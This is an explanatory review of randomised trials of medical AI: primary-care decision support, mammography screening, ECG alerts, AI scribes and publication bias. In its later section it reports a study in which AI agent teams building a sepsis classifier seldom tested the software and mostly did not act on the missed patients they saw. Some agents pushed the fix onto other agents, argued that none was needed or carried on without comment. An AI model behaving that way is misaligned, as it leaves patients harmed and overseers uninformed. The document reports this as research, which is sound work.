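The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning to the clinic with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference could be due to chance. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the group without it died or were hospitalized, and reviewers did not attribute any of these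 events to the AI.

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The odds of treatment failure were about 8% higher with the AI in the raw numbers, but 23% lower after adjustment. The most likely reason is that the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The team randomised officers, not patients, so chance could place many of the AI group's officers at one clinic and few at another. The clinic in Zimmerman, the trial's largest, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment failures were more common at the clinics with many AI patients, for reasons unrelated to the AI, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was.

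An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 24 of 750 (3.2%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 4 of 250 (1.6%) | 15 of 750 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The AI prevents a fifth of failures at each clinic. The overall failure rate is still higher with the AI, because three-quarters of the patients in the AI group went to clinic X, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

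In the Penda trial, the estimated effect favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Officers also vary in how they work and which patients they see, and with about 50 officers in each group, a few unusual ones could noticeably change the raw rates.

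NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and added that it was not statistically significant. That percentage comes from the adjusted odds ratio, although the AI group had eight more failures than the other group. The adjusted figure is probably the better estimate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the AI group had fewer failures.

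### Patients lost at a later stage

The trial also recorded what happened to patients who might have type 2 diabetes.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients considered | 2,904 | 2,896 |
| Classified as at risk | 1,447 (50%) | 1,578 (54%) |
| Tested, among those at risk | 74 (5.1%) | 92 (5.8%) |

In both groups, about 19 out of 20 patients classified as at risk had no test. If a better AI helped officers to classify 10% more patients as at risk, the extra 145 patients would have about 7 tests between them at the same testing rate. Doubling the testing rate without changing the AI would add 74 tests. But officers classified half the patients as at risk, so they may have had good reasons not to test most of them. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that fewer patients counted as at risk in the AI group because the AI had recognised that some already had diabetes.

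Most patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure also did not start treatment. In the AI group, 23 of 132 (17%) started it, compared with 36 of 153 (24%) in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefits of treating diabetes or high blood pressure usually take years to appear, so an outcome measured after 14 days would miss nearly all of them even if every patient had started treatment.

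### Fewer errors on paper

An earlier study at 15 of Penda's clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. It compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a nearly identical tool. Physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When staff later telephoned patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. All but one of the researchers worked for Penda Health or OpenAI, which makes the model.

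The two Penda studies are compatible because the 2025 study mainly counted errors in the notes, while the 2026 trial mainly counted treatment failures. Clinicians with the AI wrote better plans in both studies, but neither found a clear benefit to patients.

The 2025 figures also suggest that many of the errors did little short-term harm. The AI prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. If that is a 13% reduction, more than half of visits without the AI must have had a treatment error. Yet fewer than 5% of patients said they were not feeling better. Many common illnesses get better whatever the clinician does, and some of the errors were omissions, such as not planning a follow-up visit. A tool could correct many such errors without changing how many patients recover within two weeks.

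Reviewers who see only the notes may also overestimate how much care has improved. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician separately examined each patient, provided the actual treatment, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Because of an early software error, the team used these ratings only for later patients, about 450 in most comparisons.

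The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and said that the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. However, the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the share for the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, which could be due to chance. The share of plans with a missing drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

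Academic doctors rated the plans for 59 of the patients from written records. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. The physicians who had examined these patients found errors in 93% of the original plans, and the rate was only about 4 points lower for the revised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The 59 patients were not typical, because the team chose cases where the physician saw serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. Much of the disagreement between the two groups of doctors seems to have been about uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have known more about its long-term risks, or the physicians may have realised that some patients would not keep up a more intensive treatment.

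Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. After receiving the AI's comments, health workers ordered anaemia tests for 14.5% of patients, up from 9.1% in their original plans. About 10.9% of patients had anaemia. The original plans would have left nearly all of these cases untested, and the revised plans missed almost as many, so almost all the extra tests were for people without anaemia. The AI did reduce unnecessary malaria tests.

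No patient in the Nigerian study received treatment based on the AI's advice, so it did not measure effects on health. It does give a reason to be cautious about the better treatment plans in the Penda trial. A panel judged those plans from notes, and officers could copy the AI's text into their notes, so some plans may have improved more in the notes than in the care patients received.

### Computerised monitoring during labour

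Trials produced disappointing results of this kind before today's AI existed. During labour, staff may monitor the baby's heart rate continuously and look for patterns that suggest a lack of oxygen, but these patterns are hard to read. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, tested software that analysed the heart rate and showed coloured alerts when it looked abnormal. Between 2010 and 2013, they randomly assigned 47,062 women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland to monitoring with or without the software.

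The team expected staff to recognise more abnormal patterns and care to improve as a result, so that fewer babies would die or suffer serious harm. There were 172 poor outcomes in the software group and 171 in the other, or 0.7% in each (risk ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). The software also made no significant difference to the children's development at age two or to the number of caesareans.

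The problem may have come after staff recognized an abnormal heart rate. The software did not recommend any action, and the staff had no extra training in how to respond. Experts reviewed 71 of the babies with poor outcomes and judged that better care might have prevented the harm in 14 of 35 cases with the software and 13 of 36 without it. If misreading the heart rate had been the main cause of poor care, and the software had fixed it, that share should have been lower with the software. But with so few cases, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

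*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, a review of fetal monitoring, questions the result because the same staff looked after both groups of women. Seeing the alerts may have taught them to read the heart rate better without the software, which would have made the two groups more alike. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew they were in a trial. Penda's officers in both groups also worked in the same clinics, although only those in the AI group could use the tool.

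Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, cite INFANT as a warning that higher accuracy does not necessarily lead to better outcomes. But INFANT did not measure whether staff read the heart rate more accurately with the software. If they did not read it more accurately, the software failed at that earlier stage.

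### Three readings of a null result

A trial has a null result when the difference between its groups could be due to chance. A null result for an AI tool has at least three possible explanations. The tool may have no effect on patients even when people act on its output, for instance because it corrects errors that didn't matter. It may be able to help, but a later stage blocks the effect. Or it may help slightly, but the trial was too small to detect this. A hospital should probably drop the tool in the first case, fix the later stage in the second, and wait for a larger trial in the third.

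The confidence interval helps to show whether a trial was large enough. In the table, a ratio below 1 favours the software.

| Trial | Outcome | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LungIMPACT | Time to lung cancer diagnosis | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
| Penda Health | Odds of treatment failure | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| INFANT | Risk of a poor outcome for the baby | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |

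For a typical wait of 46 days, the LungIMPACT interval runs from about 8 days shorter to about 7 days longer. It rules out a reduction as large as the one in the 2022 trial, but not the half-day that faster reports might have saved. INFANT's interval rules out the halving of poor outcomes that the trial was designed to detect, but it allows a reduction of 18%, or about 30 fewer babies with a poor outcome among 23,000.

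The Penda result is the most compatible with a benefit. The team had planned to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. They conclude that any effect is probably modest, which is reasonable in absolute terms. But if 20 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have a treatment failure, preventing 13 would cut failures by more than half.

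Even a small effect could be worth having, because running the model cost about 4 cents per patient. If the estimate of 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients is right, preventing each failure would cost about $8, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That is about 14 times as many as the Penda trial enrolled.

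A larger trial of the same kind would still not distinguish a useless tool from one whose benefit is blocked at a later stage, because both leave patients no better off. Researchers can look for such a problem by measuring the later stages, as in the Penda diabetes figures. They can't just compare patients whose officers followed the advice with patients whose officers ignored it, because officers may be more likely to follow advice for certain kinds of patient. A more reliable test is to change the later stage as well and see whether patients then benefit. The 2022 chest X-ray trial comes close to this, since it combined immediate reports with same-day scans, although radiographers rather than AI read the X-rays.

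A blockage is the most likely explanation for LungIMPACT, because so few patients in either group had a prompt CT scan. All three explanations may apply to the Penda trial. Some corrected errors probably made no difference within 14 days, officers often followed good advice only partly, and the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. INFANT's result is harder to explain because nobody measured whether the software improved the first stage.

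### What a widely quotable headline rests on

In October 2026, the medical AI researcher Yesil published *Primary Care AI Fails to Improve Patient Outcomes*, a short article about a systematic review. The review, *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026), covers publications from 2011 to 2025 and includes 10 studies of AI tools that clinicians used with real patients. Only two were trials measuring outcomes that matter directly to patients.

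One of these trials involved 184 children with asthma. Asthma attacks or other worsening occurred in 12% of the children whose clinicians had the AI and 15% of the other children. The odds ratio was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.96, so the result is consistent with a large benefit or a large harm. The other trial involved 724 adults having physiotherapy for muscle and joint pain. About 55% of patients in each group reported an overall improvement. On a measure of daily functioning, 59.7% of the AI group and 70.3% of the usual-care group had a clinically important improvement. Physiotherapists mostly used the AI to confirm what they already did, so the trial provides little evidence of what would happen if they followed it.

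The headline therefore rests on two trials, one of them very small, and neither tested a large language model. The review's cut-off date also excludes the Penda trial. Jain and colleagues are more cautious than the headline. They say the evidence did not demonstrate a benefit to patients, and rate its certainty as low.

A second review from the same month, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026), includes both of these trials among its 11 studies. It found more consistent improvements in clinicians' work, such as screening and referral, than in patients' health. None of the 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, so a reader can't tell whether the tools that failed to help patients gave poor advice or good advice that clinicians didn't follow.

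## When better accuracy does improve outcomes

AI has a better record outside primary care. In a large Swedish trial, AI made breast cancer screening more accurate and greatly reduced radiologists' work. In hospital care, AI alerts reduced deaths in one large trial, and AI advice reduced strokes and similar events in another.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this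 reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, before the next screening round or within two years. Screening missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the mammogram. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds. The table combines the interval cancer results with counts of recalls and detected cancers from an earlier report on the trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025).

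| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (recalls without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers and raised only 7 more false alarms. They could not have done this just by recalling more women, because that would normally add many more false alarms than cancers.

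The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that using AI would not increase interval cancers by 20% or more compared with standard reading. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal because 1.18 is below 1.20, but the result is consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the team as saying that the study was "not powered to show superiority".

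The interval cancer rate is also a surrogate outcome, and MASAI did not test whether fewer women died. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that this rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". This is plausible, because a cancer that appears between screenings is often harder to treat.

### What the extra cancers were

The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, but it should have had about 76 fewer if all the 76 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have made cancer about equally common in the two groups, so the 65 additional diagnoses need an explanation.

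Some of the difference may be chance. Standard screening would probably have found some of these cancers at the next round, so the AI led to an earlier diagnosis for those women. Other cancers may never have made the women ill, and treating those cancers would have done harm without benefit. Comparing the two groups at the next screening round would help separate these possibilities, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the extra ones were diagnosed early.

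The 65 diagnoses also affect the sensitivity figures. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or in the interval, so it is 338/420 for the AI group. With 93 interval cancers, as in the other group, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. So most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't depend on any woman avoiding an interval cancer.

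The types of cancer found give some reason for optimism, because 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and most of these were the small tumours screening is meant to find, which had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The AI did not raise sensitivity for in situ cancers, which was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without it, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

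The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. There were 38 large ones, compared with 48 in the other group, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues do not test these differences statistically. Earlier treatment probably helped some of the women in the AI group, but the trial can't show how many.

### Electrocardiogram alerts and deaths

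*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 doctors at two hospitals in Taiwan. For patients in the alert group, doctors received an AI report, plus a warning if the patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of the general population. About 10% of the hospital patients had scores that high.

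Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a difference of about one death per 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly deaths occurred in the two groups, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Topol noted in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier published randomised trials of medical AI had reducing mortality as its primary outcome.

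The model's accuracy probably contributed to the result. The reduction in deaths was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69), and those in the alert group received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. If the software had flagged the same number of patients at random, most would have been in little danger, and extra care would have saved few lives.

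If the alerts did save lives, they also made the model look less accurate, as can happen with any prediction that doctors act on.

One reason for caution is that the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The estimated reduction of 93% is implausibly large for a warning that doesn't recommend treatment, and its confidence interval is very wide (44% to 99%). Lin and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand how the alerts reduced deaths. Thirteen of the researchers may profit from use of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

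Some of the same researchers later tested an alert for a weak heartbeat in a randomised trial of 13,631 hospital patients (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*). The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat, and the trial counted 50% or less as low. Doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the control group, but 30-day mortality was about the same, at 4.3% and 4.5% (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17).

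This is a weak test of whether the diagnoses helped. The alert led to about four extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and drugs for a weak heart often take longer than 30 days to make a difference. The reason for the extra diagnoses is also unclear, because doctors ordered heart scans for about 17% of patients in both groups. Tsai and colleagues think the alerts helped doctors choose the right patients to scan.

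Another trial in Taiwan, described in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026), tested ECG alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Doctors who received alerts diagnosed more cases and prescribed more drugs to prevent blood clots. Strokes and deaths did not differ significantly, but with 520 patients the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference.

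These trials tested different alerts, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 2024 result. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, includes no other randomised trial that measured deaths as its primary outcome and found a reduction.

### What reviews of randomised trials find

Most published randomised trials of medical AI report a benefit. *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* (Marwaha and Kvedar, 2022) discusses a review by Zhou and colleagues that found no benefit in nearly 40% of 65 trials. The table compares this review with three others, including the one Rudzicz cites.

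| Review | Trials | Share reporting a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2021 | 65 | Just over 60% |
| Lam and colleagues, 2022 | 39 | 77% |
| Review cited by Rudzicz, 2024 | 86 | 81% |
| Ong and colleagues, 2026 (heart disease and stroke only) | 31 | 71% |

The reviews are not independent, because some trials probably appear in more than one. They also count a trial with 80 patients as much as one with 80,000. In *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022), 35 of the 39 trials had fewer than 1,000 participants. The largest trial in the review by Ong and colleagues covered about 1.55 million patients in the UK. In that trial, giving doctors AI stethoscopes and training in their use did not increase diagnoses of heart failure.

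Many of the benefits are also surrogate outcomes. Marwaha and Kvedar note that the trials in Zhou's review mostly measured performance on a specific task, such as finding growths in the bowel. Lam and colleagues judged that AI had improved "clinically relevant" outcomes in 21 of the 30 trials that favoured it, but their definition included further tests and changes in treatment (level 4 on the ladder) as well as survival (level 5).

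Only 3 of the 31 trials that Ong and colleagues reviewed had a primary outcome such as death, a stroke or the return of a disease. Patients did better with AI in all three. One was the ECG trial by Lin and colleagues. In another, hospitals in China used AI to help doctors treat 21,603 patients who had just had a stroke. Over three months, the rate of new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease was 26% lower with AI (hazard ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). In the third, AI guided doctors as they treated the heart tissue responsible for atrial fibrillation, and the condition returned less often.

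These results are evidence against the view that AI only improves surrogate outcomes. But none of the three trials compared a more accurate model with a less accurate one. The stroke system, for example, may have helped by reminding doctors of the recommended drugs, which a simple checklist might also have done. Ong and colleagues rated only 7 of their 31 trials as having a low risk of bias. In most of the trials, doctors knew which patients were in the AI group.

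### How unpublished trials could change the picture

Publication bias occurs when researchers are more likely to publish a trial that found a benefit than one that did not. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* found that only 41 (30%) of 136 registered AI trials completed before 2021 disclosed results within three years.

Missing trials on this scale could greatly inflate the share of positive results. Suppose researchers complete 100 trials and AI helps in 50 of them. If they publish 23 of the 50 successes and 7 of the 50 failures, readers will see 30 trials, 77% of them positive. That matches the share in Lam's review, even though AI helped in only half of the trials in this example.

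Nobody knows what the unpublished trials found. Some may have been late, and AI researchers may be no more selective about what they publish than other researchers. Among trials approved by one Spanish hospital's ethics committee, 31% had disclosed results within three years, but for cancer trials the figure was 61% within two years. Selective publication is less of a concern for a large registered trial such as MASAI, because other researchers would notice if its results never appeared.

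### When accuracy is enough evidence

Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes asked in 2006 when doctors can adopt a new test on evidence of accuracy alone, without a trial that follows patients to their final outcome. Their answer, in outline, is that the new test must find the same kind of cases as the old one, an effective treatment must exist for those cases, and the later steps in care must stay the same. If all three hold, existing treatment trials show how much good it does to find one more case.

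If all three conditions hold, anyone who knows the change in accuracy can estimate the change in harm:

change in harm = (extra false alarms × harm of a false alarm) − (extra cases found × benefit of finding a case).

The first condition is often hard to meet, because a more sensitive test may find milder disease. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) in women with breast cancer, which detects areas of cancer that other scans miss. Women often have more extensive surgery as a result, but it is unclear whether this improves their health. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson) describes a more sensitive test for blood clots that found additional, insignificant clots without improving outcomes.

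Even when there is evidence that a test changes treatment, these conditions still have to hold for outcomes to improve. *Systematic review of the effects of care*, which covers rules that help doctors make a diagnosis, cites an analysis of many randomised trials of diagnostic tests. In those trials, a test's effect on later tests and treatment did not correlate with its effect on patients' outcomes. Small trials measure outcomes imprecisely, which would make any real correlation look weaker.

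MASAI meets two of the conditions well. Effective treatments for breast cancer exist, and the steps after the mammogram stayed nearly the same. Women noticed no difference at the screening appointment, and clinics recalled only 8% more women, so a new bottleneck was unlikely. If the first condition also held, the change in harm would be 7 times the harm of a false alarm minus 76 times the benefit of finding a cancer, so the AI would do more good than harm unless a false alarm did at least about 11 times as much harm as finding a cancer did good.

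The first condition holds only in part, because the extra cancers included more small and in situ ones. Even if, very pessimistically, 65 of the 76 women had harmless cancers and only the other 11 benefited, the AI would still do more good than harm if the benefit to each of those 11 was more than about six times the harm of one unnecessary treatment. This ignores the few extra false alarms. The true balance is probably much better, because the next screening round would have found many of the 65 cancers anyway. Staub and colleagues recommend randomised trials of treating the extra cancers if doctors doubt that it helps.

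The case for using AI to save radiologists' time needs less evidence. A health service that only wants to replace some second readings needs to know that patients will do about as well as before, and MASAI provides good evidence of this. Care could also improve elsewhere if radiologists use the saved time to read other scans sooner.

In LungIMPACT, faster reports could help patients only if the later steps also happened sooner, but the wait for a CT scan did not change. The ECG alerts don't meet the conditions either, because a high risk of death is not a disease with a standard treatment. Lin and colleagues had to count deaths to find out whether the alerts helped, because accuracy could not have shown it.

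## How errors pass from one AI step to the next

In the trials described so far, a person usually read the AI's output and decided what to do. The output can also go to another AI. For example, AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect that such tools may soon suggest diagnoses and treatments based on conversations that the doctors don't closely remember.

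Suppose a man tells his doctor that he has lost weight and feels tired, and the scribe leaves this out of the note. A diagnostic model that reads the note can't tell whether the man doesn't have these symptoms or the scribe omitted them. The note reads well and has a doctor's signature, so nothing marks it as faulty.

The origin of a mistake also gets lost. If the scribe writes that the man has diabetes when he doesn't, another program may copy this into a referral letter. A third program may then find diabetes in two documents and treat the diagnosis as confirmed. The danger is greater if one model both writes and reads the note, because it may make the same mistake twice, such as confusing two drugs with similar names. Models from different companies may share such mistakes too, as in the forecasting experiments.

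### Errors in AI-written notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at a Californian health system in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe. In July and August 2024, the doctors checked 356 of its draft notes. They found omissions in 18.0% of the notes, invented statements in 11.5%, and misattributed or wrongly included remarks in 9.3%. In 19 notes (5.3%), an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another left out a patient's weight loss and fatigue, as in the example above.

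Doctors should correct the drafts before signing them, but they changed nothing in 143 of the 960 notes with editing data (14.9%). If serious errors were as common in those notes as in the others, about 8 in every 1,000 notes would enter the record with a serious error and no edits. The true share of notes that enter the record with a serious error could be lower, because a doctor who sees one will probably fix it, or higher, because a doctor may tidy a note's wording and miss a wrong dose.

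Error rates also depend on what researchers count. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes, mentions rates of about 1–3% for invented content, but notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions. Scribes have probably improved since 2024, but omissions seem to be a general weakness. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products, and all six left something out.

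Many wrong entries look just like correct ones. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that takes medication histories from video as well as sound. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong (2%). In one case it recorded an allergy to prawns as no known allergies, and in another it replaced a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin with one of solifenacin and tamsulosin. Both wrong entries are ordinary, so a later program that checked only for impossible values would accept them.

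Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested whether AI scribes copy an interpreter's mistakes into their notes. They acted out five consultations between Spanish-speaking patients and English-speaking clinicians, in which the interpreter deliberately made a total of 20 errors. One scribe copied 11 of the errors (55%) and another copied 12 (60%).

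In one scene, a patient said in Spanish that they didn't hear well and had a ringing in one ear, and the interpreter mentioned only the ringing. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". The scribe had turned an omission into a denial, which a diagnostic model might well treat as evidence against hearing loss. If such denials don't count as passed-on errors, the two rates fall to 45% and 55%.

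The scribes also corrected some errors. When the interpreter left out a patient's wheezing, one scribe recorded it anyway, apparently from the original Spanish. A model that receives only the finished note can't recover such an omission, however accurate it is. A hospital that wants a second AI to catch a scribe's omissions therefore needs to give it the recording or transcript.

None of these studies gave the notes to a diagnostic model, so they don't show how many wrong diagnoses the errors would cause. Many errors in notes have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Researchers could measure the effect by giving a diagnostic model the scribe's draft and a corrected version of the same note, then comparing its answers.

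### Unsafe steps behind a correct diagnosis

A single AI system can also carry its errors from one decision about a patient to the next. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen and colleagues tested how AI systems respond to correction and rated the decisions that came before the final diagnosis. They used 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 admissions to an American hospital, and 108 written cases from a public benchmark. At each stage of a case, the AI saw the test results available by then and its own earlier decisions. It then chose tests and treatments and decided whether to send the patient home.

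Each test, treatment, discharge plan and factual claim received one score for validity, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and another for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The scores are separate because an unjustified blood test may be unacceptable but almost harmless, while a reasonable treatment may carry a real risk. Each decision received the harm score of its most harmful part, and any important action it left out counted as a part. Decisions with a harm score of 2 or above were considered potentially unsafe.

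A language model scored every decision. For a sample of 300 complete runs, three people with clinical backgrounds also scored each decision, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements. The table uses the human scores, weighted to represent all the runs.

| Source of cases | Acceptable final diagnoses that followed at least one potentially unsafe decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
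| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 42.9% to 66.9% |
| American hospital | 76.2% | 59.5% to 87.5% |
| Written cases | 39.6% | 25.8% to 55.3% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the strongest models ran only on the Chinese cases. On those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of runs, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action.

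The percentages are high partly because each case involves several decisions that could go wrong. The Chinese cases had an average of almost four decisions before the final one, and between 23% and 28% of these were potentially unsafe. If the unsafe decisions had fallen at random, about 69% of runs would have contained at least one. The lower figure of 55.2% may mean that unsafe decisions cluster in the same runs. An AI that omits a drug in one decision may omit it again in the next, or some patients may be harder to treat. The figure may also be lower because runs that end in a correct diagnosis are safer than the rest.

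These ratings describe harm that could have happened, since no patient received the AI's care. Raters also found harm hard to judge. In a pilot, ten of them rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the harm was at least moderate was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the human raters. Finding out whether the AI systems were more dangerous than doctors would require rating doctors' decisions in the same way.

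### A team of agents builds a sepsis classifier

When several AI agents share a job, the combined result can be faulty even if each agent does its own part well. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a project manager agent divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different programmer agent. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model.

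The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep average spending to no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. No software could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget would cover treatment for only 14. Software that kept to the budget would therefore miss at least half of the sepsis cases.

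Software built by teams of agents usually caught fewer cases than software built by a single agent. The gap in sensitivity was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. It was about 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't mean a model will have a small gap on another.

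Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model check the agents' transcripts to see whether any agent had run the finished software on real data, seen it miss patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. In ordinary teams, an agent saw harmful results in only about 27% of sepsis runs, averaged across the models. Some agents that saw the harm tried to fix the software. Others wrote that another agent should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or carried on without comment.

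Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it reduced the gap to 4 points. This suggests that teams did worse largely because no agent took responsibility for the whole system. But the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so other differences between the runs may have contributed. In the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance.

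Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for its safety, with authority to change any module. This raised sensitivity by an average of 32 points over ordinary teams.

The study used only Claude models and a task with two conflicting goals. A team whose software missed more patients also spent less money, so part of the gap may reflect a different choice between the goals rather than a mistake. A hospital would still want to know about that choice, but an agent that never ran the finished software could not report it.

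### Step accuracy and the length of a task

Suppose an AI gets each step of a task right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive from the product rule that the longest task it can finish with probability s has about

ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps.

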